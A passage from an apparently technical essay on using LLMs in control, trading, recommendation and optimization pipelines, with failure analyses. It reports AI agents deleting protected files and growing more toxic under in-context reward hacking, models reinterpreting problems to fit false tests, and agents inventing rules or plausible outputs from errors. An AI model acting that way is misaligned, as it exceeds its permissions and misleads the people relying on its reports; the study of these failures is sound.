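| GPT-4o-mini | Not reported | 1.29 |
| Llama 3.2 | Not reported | 1.88 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | Not reported | 2.12 |

The paper's abstract describes the LLM's performance as similar to PID's. That is fair for the real heaters, where GPT-3.5's error was 35% larger than PID's, but in the simulation its error was about three times PID's.

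The LLMs made basic mistakes in physics. In one case, a model gave both heaters equal power although one was already hotter. In another, it ignored heat loss. When asked to predict a temperature over 30 seconds, a model treated the whole period as a single step, and its prediction was 3.3 degrees too high. The true rise between seconds 3 and 30 was only half a degree. On the real heaters, the range check sent back GPT-3.5's proposals 20 times, even though the prompt stated the range.

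Delays were also a problem. On the real rig, the LLM took 11 to 73 seconds to decide, with an average of 34, while the heaters stayed at their previous setting. Its decisions were therefore based on out-of-date temperatures. As the calculation with K = 15 showed, a delay can make a stable controller unstable without any change in its decisions, although slow heaters tolerate delays better than most equipment does.

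All these models are old. A current one would probably make fewer mistakes and might beat PID on average error, but it still wouldn't provide the assurance that a proof does. The experiment measured errors at one set temperature with one kind of disturbance. With the heater proof, an engineer can say what happens at temperatures nobody has tried, and can name the assumption to check if something goes wrong. Nobody can do this for the LLM, so engineers have to rely on statistical evidence from long tests instead.

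A system with a safety proof still needs testing. The PID controller's error was more than three times as large on the real heaters as in the simulation, where its designer's assumptions held much better.

Vyas and Mercangöz also asked LLMs to find a route from a faulty state to normal operation on a map of permitted transitions. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini always found a valid route within five corrections, while a small Llama model failed on most of the larger maps. The missing proof matters less in this task because a few lines of code can check a route against the map before any step is carried out. Like the limits a parser sets on trades, this guarantee holds whichever model is used. However, it depends on the map being accurate, and the study used random graphs rather than maps of a real plant.

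### Robots that act on camera images

Vision-language-action models combine both obstacles. They are large, and "don't hit a person" has no formula in terms of pixels.

The taxiing controller in VNN-COMP shows how researchers deal with the second obstacle today. It steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. To verify it, researchers placed a second network in front of it that generates images from four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two numbers that vary the surroundings. A tool can then check the combined network over a range of those numbers. The result covers every image the generator can produce within that range, but not a real photograph containing something the generator wasn't trained to produce, such as a puddle.

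For robots, *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (Grover, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) lists a "safety and verification gap" among eight barriers to running large models on board. This gap covers failures that occur when a model in the control loop produces a made-up state of the world or runs in conditions unlike its training data. Most of the other barriers concern timing, which a stability proof also depends on. OpenVLA, a model with 7 billion parameters, needs about 14 GB of memory and must reread its weights for every token of an action. On a computer that moves 100 GB per second, that takes 0.14 seconds per token, so a seven-token action takes about a second. Sensor data uses the same memory, which makes the delay irregular. Models that refine a whole movement in repeated passes often produce only one or two updates per second, although a single-pass version has exceeded 60.

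Faster hardware and smaller models will shorten these delays, but a stability proof needs an upper limit on the delay, not just a low average. Grover and colleagues favour using a large model for slow reasoning and a small one for fast control. This split also helps with assurance, because the control model may be small enough to verify with the methods that worked on the quadrotor.

### What certification requires

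Certification authorities want evidence that the developers wrote down what the system must do, and that the system does this and nothing else. They rarely insist on a mathematical proof.

DO-178C (2011), the main standard for airborne software, requires developers of the most critical functions to trace every requirement to the code and to tests. They must also show that the tests exercised every decision in the code, and that each condition in a decision affected its outcome. A neural network can pass these coverage checks without proving much. Its code is mostly multiplication and addition, so a few inputs will exercise all of it, but its behaviour depends on weights that are not covered by any requirement. Aerospace firms have turned to verification partly for this reason. For example, Collins Aerospace contributed to VNN-COMP a set of networks that estimate how long an aircraft part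 will last. One property to verify is that the estimate stays in an expected range whenever the sensor readings lie in given ranges.

Aviation regulators have begun to write separate rules for learned components. In 2024 guidance for models that finish learning before they enter service, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asked for "learning assurance", meaning evidence about the training data, the training process and how well the model performs on new inputs. The agency proposed similar formal specifications in November 2025 and consulted on them into early 2026. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap also distinguishes systems that have stopped learning from those that continue. A hosted LLM is hard to fit into either scheme if its provider can replace it without the operator's consent. A team that wants to use one in aviation should at least secure a fixed version.

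Industrial plants follow IEC 61508 and, in the process industries, IEC 61511. These standards assign each safety function an integrity level from 1 to 4. For a function that operates continuously, level 1 allows fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, and level 3 fewer than one per 10 million. The controller in the earlier example has about ten breaches a year. If each breach were dangerous, it would fail about once every 830 hours, which is 120 times the limit for level 1.

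The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at safety integrity level 2 and above. The 2024 technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 is more flexible and sorts AI components into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for the first class. The second needs additional methods that developers can identify, and no known set of methods is sufficient for the third. An LLM that directly sets a heater's power would very likely fall into the third class.

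These levels apply to safety functions, which in many plants the everyday controller doesn't perform. A separate system shuts the heater off if the temperature rises too far, and that system is the one rated. A team can then replace the controller with an LLM without certifying the LLM to the same level, as long as the shut-off has its own sensor, its own logic and its own way to cut the power, and the LLM can't change any of them.

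## Working out how the new component will fail

An independent shut-off stops a heater from overheating a room, whatever controls the heater. It does not help if the room stays two degrees too cold all winter, and a similar shut-off would not stop a trading agent from slowly losing its owner's money to fees. A team can catch failures like these only if it has worked out beforehand what they would look like.

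### Failure-mode tables for a heater

Engineers usually list the ways a component can fail in a table. For each failure, the table gives the cause, a sign that a person or program could observe, the effect and the method of detection. A sign is not enough by itself because people may not see it. Knight's emails about Power Peg, for example, went largely unread.

A table for the PID temperature controller might begin like this:

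| Cause | Sign | Effect | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The heater is too weak for a very cold day | Power stays at its maximum (saturation) | The room stays cold, then overheats when the weather improves, because the integral has kept growing | Alarm after 30 minutes at full power |
| The sensor's wire breaks | No reading arrives | The controller has no error to work from | Alarm on any missing value |
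| The sensor sticks at a low value | The reading never changes and power climbs | The room overheats | Alarm on an unchanging reading |
| K is too high | The temperature swings around the set point | Discomfort and wear | Count the swings per hour |

In a PID controller, saturation, a missing value and a stuck sensor all push a number to an extreme or freeze it, so a simple threshold can trigger an alarm. Some failures are less obvious. If the sensor reads two degrees too high, the room stays two degrees too cold and every number looks normal. But the formula has only one input and three constants, so an engineer can go through it term by term and produce a nearly complete list of the ways it can fail.

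Now suppose an LLM sets the heater's power, as in Vyas and Mercangöz's experiment. The weak heater and the faulty sensor are still there, and the table needs new rows:

| Cause | Sign | Effect | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reading arrives | A normal-looking power, based on a guessed temperature | The room drifts | Code that checks the reading before calling the model |
| The model leaves heat loss out of its calculation | Power slightly too low, with a sensible explanation | The room settles below the set point | Comparison with the old controller's average error |
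| Someone moves a sentence in the prompt | Different power for the same readings | Unknown until someone tests it | Replay of recorded readings with both prompts |
| The model answers slowly | Power stays the same for several cycles | Decisions rest on old temperatures | A timer |

Of these, only the slow answer would trip an ordinary alarm. The broken-wire row is the most instructive, because a fault that visibly stops a PID controller can leave an LLM producing plausible numbers.

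### Errors that look like answers

LLM agents tend to produce a number when they should not. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) studies cases where an agent's data source returns wrong data without reporting an error. Even when a warning accompanied the suspect data, agents gave wrong answers 70.1% of the time. Many mentioned the warning and then answered anyway. Adding a short passage to the prompt that allowed the answer "cannot be determined" cut the rate to 18.2%. A replacement component therefore needs a permitted output that means "no answer", and the next component needs a rule for handling it.

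*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes how such errors reach people. Wu runs a personal-assistant system with about 40 scheduled jobs and wrote up 22 incidents from eight weeks. In one, a logging bug saved a server's error page where the system expected news. The LLM turned the error messages into an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", and the system sent it out as a routine digest. Wu calls this behaviour "fail-plausible". The system had 4,286 unit tests, but people reading the output caught about 70% of the silent failures.

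Only 4 of Wu's 22 incidents involved invented content. The others were mostly ordinary software faults, such as a skipped installation step or an error message that one program discarded before another could read it. Wu included only failures that had gone unnoticed for a while, so the study can't be used to estimate how common such failures are. *MAESTRO* (2026), which tested systems made of several LLM agents, counted both silent and non-silent failures and classed about 75% as silent.

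Wu's automated checks prevented none of the 15 incidents Wu later reviewed, but the checks added afterwards would stop 87% of them from recurring. A failure-mode table is likely to develop in the same way, with entries added after failures occur, which is a good reason to have someone read a sample of the new component's output from the first day.

### Invented rules and misplaced sentences

The most detailed public record of general models failing at a live job comes from two fleets of trading agents. The DX Research Group built and ran both fleets and wrote the reports, so nearly all the figures are the operator's own. The group has an interest in its product, but it has also published a long list of the product's faults and withdrawn three of its earlier findings.

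*Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes the earlier fleet, DX Terminal Pro. For 21 days in February and March 2026, 3,505 agents traded 12 newly created joke cryptocurrencies with their owners' real money. Owners set five sliders, such as trading activity and trade size, and could add written instructions. Every few minutes, software combined these settings with prices, holdings and recent decisions into a prompt, and an LLM replied with a decision to buy, sell or observe. All the agents used the same model, Qwen3-235B.

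In tests before the launch, 57% of decisions to sell cited rules that did not exist, such as "Hierarchy rule #2". Each new prompt included earlier decisions, so an agent could invent a rule once and then find it in its own history. The share fell to 3% after the laboratory removed law-like wording from the prompt, stated that past decisions were not precedents, and forbade invented thresholds.

The laboratory's later report gives higher rates of fabrication in live operation. The rate for trades fell from 13.3% to 6.1% over three weeks, while the rate for decisions to observe stayed between 41% and 54%. The 57% and 3% figures count different decisions, so comparing them with these rates doesn't show how much the fix wore off. All of the figures are also based on the agents' written reasons, which may not be what caused the trades.

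Another failure came from the order of information in the prompt. The sentence "Every trade costs 2.3% in fees" was originally in the eighth paragraph, and 3% of the agents' written reasons mentioned fees. When the laboratory moved it to the first paragraph, 74% did, with the same model, wording and market. Agents began to turn down trades because of the fee before considering the market. Fees were the leading reason in 32.5% of decisions to observe, which fell below 10% once the prompt mentioned the fee alongside the much larger daily price movements. A TWAP algorithm reads each parameter by name, so the order of the parameters doesn't affect its decisions.

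The trading activity slider failed in a stranger way. For each of its five levels, the laboratory had added a suggested minimum share of turns in which the agent should only observe. The numbers were meant as loose guidance, but the model treated them as targets:

| Slider level | Share of turns with a trade |
|---|---|
| 3 | 10.7% |
| 4 | 12.9% |
| 5 (most active) | 8.3% |

Owners who asked for the most trading got less than those who chose the middle setting. After the laboratory replaced the percentages with comparative wording, activity again rose with the slider setting, and in the live event it ranged from 2.8% at the lowest level to 16.8% at the highest.

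This fault appeared only when the laboratory compared averages across slider levels. Nobody could have found it by reading a single decision, because each one was a valid order with a reasonable explanation. The usual technical measure, the share of trades that settle successfully, didn't reveal it either. In the live event, that share was 99.9% for trades that passed the system's checks, but it doesn't measure whether an owner had asked for those trades.

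The tests also exposed a problem with the context given to the agents. The event periodically eliminated the weakest currency and compensated its holders. When a currency called DOGPANTS was about to be eliminated, its price crashed and agents placed 4,938 sell orders in three hours, although holding it could have paid more. The prompt had put the crash ahead of the compensation. A narrow program would not have accounted for the compensation either unless a programmer had added it, but the programmer would at least have known it was missing.

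### Leverage that ignored the market

*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) covers the later fleet, which began trading in June 2026 and had included 500 to 599 agents by mid-August. Most accounts were paper accounts, which traded a pretend $10,000 at live prices. The agents traded perpetual futures, contracts that follow an asset's price and let a trader take a position larger than the money put up. If the position is five times the stake (leverage of 5), a 20% fall in price wipes out the stake. The exchange closes the position by force, or liquidates it, shortly before that point.

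A careful trader uses less leverage when prices are volatile. The laboratory sorted 6,400 closed positions into six equal bands by recent price volatility and found a median leverage of 5.0 in every band. The table compares the least and most volatile bands, and its daily figures are a simple extrapolation that treats each hour's movement as independent.

| | Calmest band | Wildest band |
|---|---|---|
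| Typical hourly movement | 0.31% | 1.75% |
| Typical daily movement | 1.5% | 8.6% |
| Median leverage | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Daily movement as a share of the stake | 7.5% | 43% |
| Positions liquidated | 0.7% | 4.3% |

An agent with leverage of 5 in the calmest band would have needed leverage below 1 in the most volatile band to take the same risk. The liquidation rate did not rise steadily with volatility, and peaked at 4.6% in the third band. But the median return worsened with each band, from a loss of about 0.1% to about 1%.

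The agents' leverage depended mainly on their owners' settings, with each step on the risk slider adding about 0.4. Across this fleet, leverage had almost no correlation with recent volatility (−0.001). A conventional program with leverage fixed at 5 would have had the same fault, but anyone could have seen it in one line of code, whereas finding it in the agents took thousands of trades. A team can detect it sooner by calculating this correlation each week.

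Liquidations were also concentrated in one configuration. Of the 205 in the sample, 128 (62%) came from trend-following agents with the trading frequency slider at its maximum, which made up about 11% of the book. If that share refers to positions, about 18% of them ended in liquidation, compared with 1.4% of all others. None of the 411 positions held by trend-following agents with lower frequency settings were liquidated. The fleet-wide average of 3.2% looks tolerable and hides these differences, so the failure-mode table should have a row for each combination of settings that users can choose, or at least for the extreme ones.

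The clearest causal result is that displaying an asset in the agents' prompts made it about 1.75 times as likely to be chosen, with a confidence interval from 1.49 to 2.06. The prompts showed the three assets that had gained the most, along with three losers and the three most heavily traded. The third- and fourth-ranked gainers were in nearly identical market conditions, but only the third appeared on the list. The decision to show three gainers rather than four therefore unintentionally influenced what the fleet bought.

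The laboratory tried to reduce liquidations by instructing agents to calculate and state how far the price could move before the exchange closed the position. Agents did so in 45% of the turns in which they opened a position, but it didn't change the size they chose. Positions with the statement ended in liquidation more often (5.8%) than those without it (1.2%). Barton and colleagues suggest that agents made the statement mostly when they were about to trade aggressively, so the comparison doesn't prove that stating a risk increases it. Still, the result gives little support to the common hope that an LLM will act more carefully if its prompt tells it to spell out the danger.

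Some failures had more to do with stored text. One agent opened 31 of 32 positions under a strategy its owner had deleted, and was still citing the strategy three weeks later. Other failures were ordinary faults in neighbouring software. In one 48-hour period, a quota error left 24 of 35 new positions without their protective orders. In the laboratory's replay tests, three leading models made decisions of indistinguishable quality, so changing the model might not have prevented many of these failures.

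These findings are limited because they come from paper accounts. The simulated exchange filled every order at the displayed price and liquidated positions later than the real one would have, so liquidations with real money would probably have come sooner. Owners may also choose riskier settings when no real money is at stake. This second objection applies less to the finding that leverage did not change, because that finding concerns how agents responded to the market under whatever settings they had.

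### Recommenders that learn from their own output

A trading agent's bad decision usually shows up in its account, but a recommender's mistakes can end up in its later training data. Conventional rankers have this problem too. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) simulated several conventional rankers and found that the variety of what each person consumed shrank over time with each one.

*EchoTrace* (Park, Lee and Lee, 2026) examined what LLMs add to the loop of recommendation and retraining. It simulated five rounds with data on films, books and local businesses, using LLMs in three roles: writing user profiles, generating extra training data about little-known items, and recommending items directly. By default, the simulated users accepted every recommendation.

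In the profiles generated for the film data, 93% of the occupations that the LLM inferred did not match the users' records. It labeled many users as film critics, an occupation that does not exist in the dataset. A format check would not catch this error. The error rate stayed above 93% in every round, so retraining did not correct it. Generated profiles and training data also pushed recommendations toward popular items, and this bias generally grew.

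The LLM that recommended items directly showed little or no such bias at the start, but it invented 4% of the films and 13% of the businesses it recommended. Checking each recommendation against the catalogue would remove these. Its reliance on its own past suggestions is harder to deal with. Park and colleagues measured which item in each user's history received the most attention inside the model. For 86% to 92% of users, it was something the system had recommended earlier. The experiment's design explains part of this, since every new item in a user's history was a recommendation. When half of the new items came from users' real histories instead, the figure fell to between 45% and 65%. On the film data, the system's ability to find items that users wanted then improved by 24% over the five rounds, whereas it had fallen by up to 6% in the original setup.

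The direct recommender was built on OPT-6.7B, a small model from 2022, and a current model would presumably invent fewer titles. When Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-14B wrote the profiles instead, the patterns of bias and invention were similar.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, reach a more favourable conclusion. They compared two conventional recommenders with two generative ones, which represent each product as a short series of codes and produce the codes one at a time. The table shows the average overlap between two simulated shoppers' recommendations after 15 rounds, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical).

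| Recommender | Office products | Toys and games |
|---|---|---|
| SASRec (conventional) | 0.223 | 0.050 |
| Mamba4Rec (conventional) | 0.138 | 0.037 |
| TIGER (generative) | 0.108 | 0.014 |
| OneRec (generative, built on an LLM) | 0.064 | 0.057 |

The generative systems did better on office products. On toys, the LLM-based one did slightly worse than both conventional systems, although it kept more variety within each user's list. Yang and colleagues also found that the codes became more concentrated, which a team looking only at product categories could miss.

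The two studies are compatible because Yang and colleagues measured how varied the recommendations were, while the worst results in *EchoTrace* concern false information and self-reference. A feed can be varied and still be based on invented facts about its readers. A company can watch for both problems by leaving a small random group of users on the old ranker and comparing them with the other users every month. It should also record which items users found for themselves, because those data kept the simulated system from drifting.

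### Getting worse within one session

A ranker's weights stay fixed between updates, so engineers know when its behaviour can change. An LLM agent that sees the results of its earlier attempts can change its behaviour within a single session, without any training. Pan and colleagues showed in 2024 that these changes can be harmful, and called the effect in-context reward hacking. When they had GPT-4 repeatedly rewrite tweets to increase engagement, the tweets became more toxic. In another test, an agent based on GPT-3.5 tried to delete protected files to finish its task.

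The same objective leads a feed ranker to promote quarrels that people have already written, but an LLM can write new ones.

In *LCO*, Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026) repeated the tweet experiment with four models. Toxicity rose in 55% of runs with GPT-3.5, 76% with GPT-4, 69% with Qwen2.5 and 85% with Llama 3.1. If toxicity changed at random, it would rise in about half of runs, so GPT-3.5's result is the closest to chance. Wan and colleagues then had each model list safety constraints before starting, generate several candidates and combine the safer ones. Toxicity then rose in only 37% to 53% of runs, roughly what chance would produce. In simulated office and household tasks, unsafe behaviour fell from 22–33% of cases to 4–7%. All four models are old, and another LLM, not real readers, judged how engaging the tweets were.

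Newer models have a related weakness when the feedback is wrong. In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models programming problems and swapped the expected answers of two test cases, so that a correct program would fail them. Every model they tried, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, abandoned some correct programs. The models rarely wrote the wrong answers directly into the code. More often, they reinterpreted the problem so that the false tests looked right, and solved that version instead.

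A PID controller with a faulty sensor also follows false feedback. When someone repairs the sensor, the controller recovers once the error accumulated in its integral term has cleared. GPT-5 behaved somewhat like this and often undid its mistakes when correct feedback arrived, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's results kept falling from one turn to the next. In one small model, training on deliberately false feedback cut such errors from 855 to 85, though the model did slightly worse on a separate set of problems.

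The sign to record in the failure-mode table is a trend within a session. A team should plot toxicity, position size or any other potentially harmful quantity against the number of turns since the session began, because an average over all turns can hide a rise. If the trend is upward, an easy first remedy is to start new sessions more often.

### When everyone runs the same model

A failure that is harmless in one account can be serious if thousands of accounts have it at once. For example, trading algorithms with similar rules contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010, which briefly erased nearly $1 trillion in market value. General models could make such simultaneous failures more common, because many firms may rent the same few models instead of each using its own program.

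Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, give the arithmetic. They take the part of each model's trade that is not a response to the gap between price and true value. If N models each have variance σ² in this part, and any two of them have an average correlation of ρ, then

variance of the average = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Adding models shrinks the first term toward zero but leaves the second unchanged. Ross and colleagues estimated σ² at 0.021 and ρσ² at 0.010 from seven models' answers to 64 market scenarios. A hundred such models would have a combined variance of about 0.0101, compared with 0.0002 if they were independent.

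Pairs of more capable models were more correlated, and it made no clear difference whether they came from the same company. These findings are only suggestive, because seven models provide just 21 pairs and each model appears in six of them. Other studies also found correlated outputs. Wang and Saxena cite one in which ten LLM forecasters were worth about 1.4 independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.68 if every pair was equally correlated. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) found that independent LLM trading calls shared a bias toward optimism.

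Agreement among agents can be useful. In a simulated market where agents saw a roughly accurate estimate of an asset's value, Ross and colleagues found that prices became more accurate as LLM traders replaced random ones. They then showed every agent the same eight comments, all of which said the estimate was 25% to 30% too high. When all the traders were LLMs, pricing errors reached five to seven times those in a market of random traders. Because the comments included instructions to trade on the lower figure, this test resembles an attack more than ordinary bad news.

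### Why studies of herding disagree

DX Terminal Pro is a live example of agents making the same trade at about the same time. On the third day, 1,544 of the 3,454 active agents bought a currency called FEET within one hour. They could not communicate, but each purchase raised the volume and price that the next agent saw. In another episode, agents made 438 consecutive sales of POOPCOIN, a median of 9.5 seconds apart.

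The laboratory's summary figures are less informative than these episodes. The laboratory counted 3,878 "sell cascades", in which at least ten agents sold the same currency within ten minutes. But with about 300,000 transactions in 21 days, each of the 12 currencies averaged about eight trades every ten minutes, so a busy spell could produce ten sales without herding. Barton and colleagues also report, as a sign of diversity, that 92.9% of trades occurred in five-minute periods with both buying and selling, but this would include a period with 99 purchases and one sale.

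*Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2025) found a similar risk in a simulated stock market. Agents followed their instructions closely, even when this lost money. Lopez-Lira warns that many agents with similar prompts or a shared model could therefore trade alike and destabilize prices.

*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2026) appears to contradict this. It repeats, with LLM agents, a laboratory experiment that other economists had run with financial professionals. An asset is worth either 0 or 100. Each trader receives a private signal that is right 70% of the time, sees what earlier traders did, and decides whether to buy, sell or do nothing. Traders herd when they ignore their signal and follow the crowd. In the version where following the crowd can be profitable, the professionals herded in about 6% of decisions and the LLM agents never did.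 The agents followed their private signal in 97% of decisions, compared with 51% for the professionals.

The agents avoided herding partly because they overlooked useful information. In one round, four earlier traders had bought and one had sold, and the price was 62. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned that the asset was worth 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one, so it would have sold after a bad one. Given the earlier trades, the true values were 96 and 83, so buying was right in both cases. The agents herded in 47% of decisions when Hansen and Lee guided them to maximize profit. They were also sensitive to labels. When red meant good news and green meant bad, they got a quarter of their decisions backwards.

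The main reason for the disagreement is that Hansen and Lee gave each agent its own signal. Suppose 100 agents each follow a separate signal that is right 70% of the time. About 70 will trade in the right direction and 30 in the wrong one, and their mistakes partly cancel. If all 100 follow the same signal, there is a 30% chance that they are all wrong. They still aren't herding in the economists' sense, because none is ignoring its own information. The agents in DX Terminal Pro were much closer to the second situation. They shared one model, one prompt template and one set of prices, and differed mainly in their owners' settings and holdings.

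Hansen and Lee's result is therefore reassuring about imitation but provides little evidence about shared inputs. The models they used are also old, and an owner is quite likely to tell a trading agent to maximize profit. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) notes that none of the studies it reviewed applied the standard measures of herding to live trading by agents, so nobody yet knows which behaviour dominates in real markets.

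A firm can't discover this kind of failure by testing only its own agent. It can find out which models its competitors and suppliers use, and add a row to the table for the case where they all make the same mistake at once. Likewise, if one of the firm's LLMs checks another's decisions, the team should measure how often both are wrong together, even if the models come from different companies.

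## Choosing where the general model sits in the pipeline

Many of the failures described so far can only happen while a general model is making live decisions. If the model instead writes a formula in advance and the pipeline runs that formula, a slow answer from the model doesn't delay any decisions, and moving a sentence in its prompt doesn't change the formula already running. A team can therefore avoid some of these failures by choosing where in the pipeline the model works.

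The team has four main options. The model can write a narrow optimizer offline, and the optimizer then runs without the model. It can translate a person's goal into a specification or tuning values for a solver or controller. It can propose actions to fixed logic that resolves any conflicts between them. Or it can decide directly.

### Writing the optimizer offline

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, uses LLMs to improve programs. An LLM proposes changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores the result, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe how they applied it to Borg, the software that assigns computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine with no free memory can't accept another job even if half its processors are idle, so poor assignments waste capacity. AlphaEvolve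 produced this rule for choosing a machine:

score = −( c + m + m/c + c/m )

Here c is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job needs, and m is the corresponding share for memory. Borg favours the machine with the highest score. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 4 GB of memory. A machine with 4 processors and 8 GB free scores −3, because c and m are both 0.5. A machine with 4 processors and 40 GB free scores −5.8, because the job would use half its free processors and leave too few to make use of the remaining memory.

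The rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. It had been in use for more than a year by May 2025, according to Google DeepMind (2025). Google could have used deep reinforcement learning to train a neural network to do the scoring instead. Novikov and colleagues write that the code performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. Anyone who reads the formula can see, for instance, that it divides by zero if a job needs no memory, and can ask whether the live version handles that case.

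The permitted outputs also stayed the same. Borg first works out which machines can run the job, and the rule only ranks those. A bad rule could waste capacity, but it couldn't send a job to a machine without enough memory.

*Man-Made Heuristics Are Dead. Long Live Code Generators!* (Dwivedula, Saxena et al., 2025) proposes making such searches routine. In its system, PolicySmith, a person writes a template that fixes a function's inputs and outputs and lists what the code may not do. An LLM writes candidate functions to fit the template. A checker rejects those that break the rules and returns the error messages, and an evaluator scores the rest on recorded data. The two best functions so far become examples in the next prompt.

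A test of PolicySmith used caches, which keep copies of recently requested items and delete some when full. The LLM wrote only the function that gives each item a priority, and the cache deleted the item with the lowest priority. After 20 rounds of 25 candidates, the best function matched or beat 14 established rules on the recording of requests used to develop it. Separate searches on seven other recordings had the same result, and all eight searches cost about $7 in total LLM fees.

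The functions did less well on other recordings from the same two collections, where each beat all the established rules in 14% to 64% of cases. One established rule, GDSF, had the best average in both collections, so a team that needs a single rule for all conditions might do better to keep an old one.

The published function is about 20 lines long and mostly easy to follow. It adds 20 points for each past request and subtracts points for old or large items. One line appears to compare the time of an item's last request with a typical age, which is a different quantity. The function still did well, and a reviewer can question that line, which would be much harder to do with a weight in a neural network.

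In another test, the LLM wrote code for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, to control how fast a computer sends data. The kernel has a checker that blocks code it can't confirm is safe to run. Of 100 candidates, 63 passed on the first attempt and 19 more passed after the LLM received the error messages. The checker doesn't test how well the code performs, and on a test connection the candidates that passed used anywhere from 23% to 98% of the available capacity.

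Readable code can also be meaningless. In *TRACE*, Ayala-Romero, Garcia-Saavedra and Costa-Perez (2026) had LLMs write rules for assigning tasks to processors of unknown speed. With four existing methods, the LLM received only each rule's score, and the best rules consisted of arbitrary arithmetic. One three-line rule chose a processor from the remainder after a division. Their own method, TRACE, also has LLM agents analyse the system's logs, and its rule used predicted processing times. With 50 simulated servers, TRACE's best rule scored 0.44, compared with 15.88 for the best rule from the other methods (lower is better).

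Three LLMs then rated the rules from a smaller version of the task on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Question | Remainder rule | TRACE's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Does it refer to the real state of the system? | 1.00 | 3.33 |
| Can an operator quickly find and edit the relevant logic? | 2.00 | 4.67 |
| Can a person work out its decision by hand? | 5.00 | 1.00 |

The ratings cover only one rule per method and did not come from human operators, but the contrast is still useful. The remainder rule's decisions are easy to trace, but nobody can explain why they should be good. A team that reviews machine-written code should ask for the reason behind each term and distrust any term without one, even if the rule scores well.

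Newer coding agents can rewrite whole programs instead of single functions. In *How Good Are Coding Agents at Automatic Algorithm Design?*, Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four of them on five planning problems, including factory scheduling, glass cutting and truck loading. An independent checker examined the plans, because a solver can return a plan that breaks a constraint, or no plan at all. Lv and colleagues therefore reported both how often a solver succeeded and how good its plans were. When the agents started from an expert's program for the industrial problems, they improved both measures, and in several areas the gains carried over to new cases.

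The agents did worse when they had to write a program from scratch. They beat the human-designed programs at factory scheduling, but fell far behind expert solvers at glass cutting, truck loading and finding the shortest route through thousands of cities. Even when they improved an expert's route-finding program, they gained no more than a person could by changing one parameter. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model in the study, only worked on improving existing programs for factory scheduling and route finding, so the poor results from scratch don't apply to it. For now, it is safer to give the agent the existing optimizer to improve.

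Properties of short programs are also much easier to prove than properties of neural networks. Experts spent about 20 person-years verifying seL4, an operating system kernel, but verifying a 20-line rule takes far less work. An LLM can draft the proof, and a proof checker, which is ordinary software, will reject it if any step is wrong. A team can therefore reasonably ask for a proof that its rule never divides by zero and always returns a valid score.

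The main new weakness is the evaluator. The search keeps whatever scores best, even a rule that exploits a mistake in the simulator. Google tested its Borg rule on recent workloads that the search hadn't used, and confirmed the gain with measurements after deployment. Conditions can also change later. Dwivedula and colleagues suggest that monitoring could start a new search automatically, but if new rules went live without review, the team would lose much of the benefit of readable code.

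Using the model offline largely prevents prompt injection because it never reads live posts or news. An attacker would have to get text into the code or logs that the model reads during the search. This separation also prevents the finished rule from using maintenance notes or news reports.

### Writing the specification

Some tasks change with every request, so a rule written in advance won't fit them. For these tasks, the model can turn each request into a formal problem and pass it to a solver.

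Bayat, Abate and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Enhanced Symbolic Control for Safety-Critical Applications*, tried this with a simulated vehicle that had to reach a target without hitting obstacles. They used symbolic control, which divides the vehicle's possible positions and headings into a grid of cells. For each cell and steering command, the solver works out every cell the vehicle might enter next. It then looks for commands that always lead to the target and never to a cell with an obstacle. Because the calculation includes everywhere the vehicle might go, it proves that these commands will work, as long as the solver has the right equations and obstacles.

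One study described 20 problems in three wordings each, making 60 texts. In one arrangement, GPT-4o solved the problem itself. In another, it translated the text into code for a solver. In a third, another copy of GPT-4o compared the code with the text before the solver ran.

| Arrangement | Problems solved in at least one wording | Texts solved | Problems solved in all three wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
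| LLM alone | 4 of 20 (20%) | 7 of 60 (12%) | 0 of 20 |
| LLM and solver | 14 of 20 (70%) | 34 of 60 (57%) | 9 of 20 (45%) |
| LLM, checking LLM and solver | 16 of 20 (80%) | 39 of 60 (65%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |

The paper's abstract reports the rise from 20% to 80%. The improvement is real, but a problem counts as solved in those figures if any of the three wordings worked. A person who types a request once should expect a success rate closer to 65%.

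All the errors were misreadings of the text. In one case the LLM gave the solver the wrong obstacles. The solver's proof is still valid when this happens, but it applies to a different map. The checking LLM caught most of these errors, but not all. Bayat and colleagues allowed only two rounds of correction because, in longer exchanges, the checking LLM sometimes accepted wrong code that looked valid from the code-writing LLM. Drawing the extracted obstacles on a map would be a better check, since a person could quickly compare it with the real site.

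The model can also adjust a controller that is already running. Pershing, Stone and colleagues, in *LLM-Enhanced Human-in-the-Loop MPC*, connected a small LLM to a device with two heaters under model predictive control. Operators typed requests in plain English, the LLM turned them into settings, and the operators approved each change. When an operator asked it to prevent overshooting, the LLM raised the time constant for approaching the target from 30 to 60 seconds. This worked, although the LLM also sent some commands that changed nothing.

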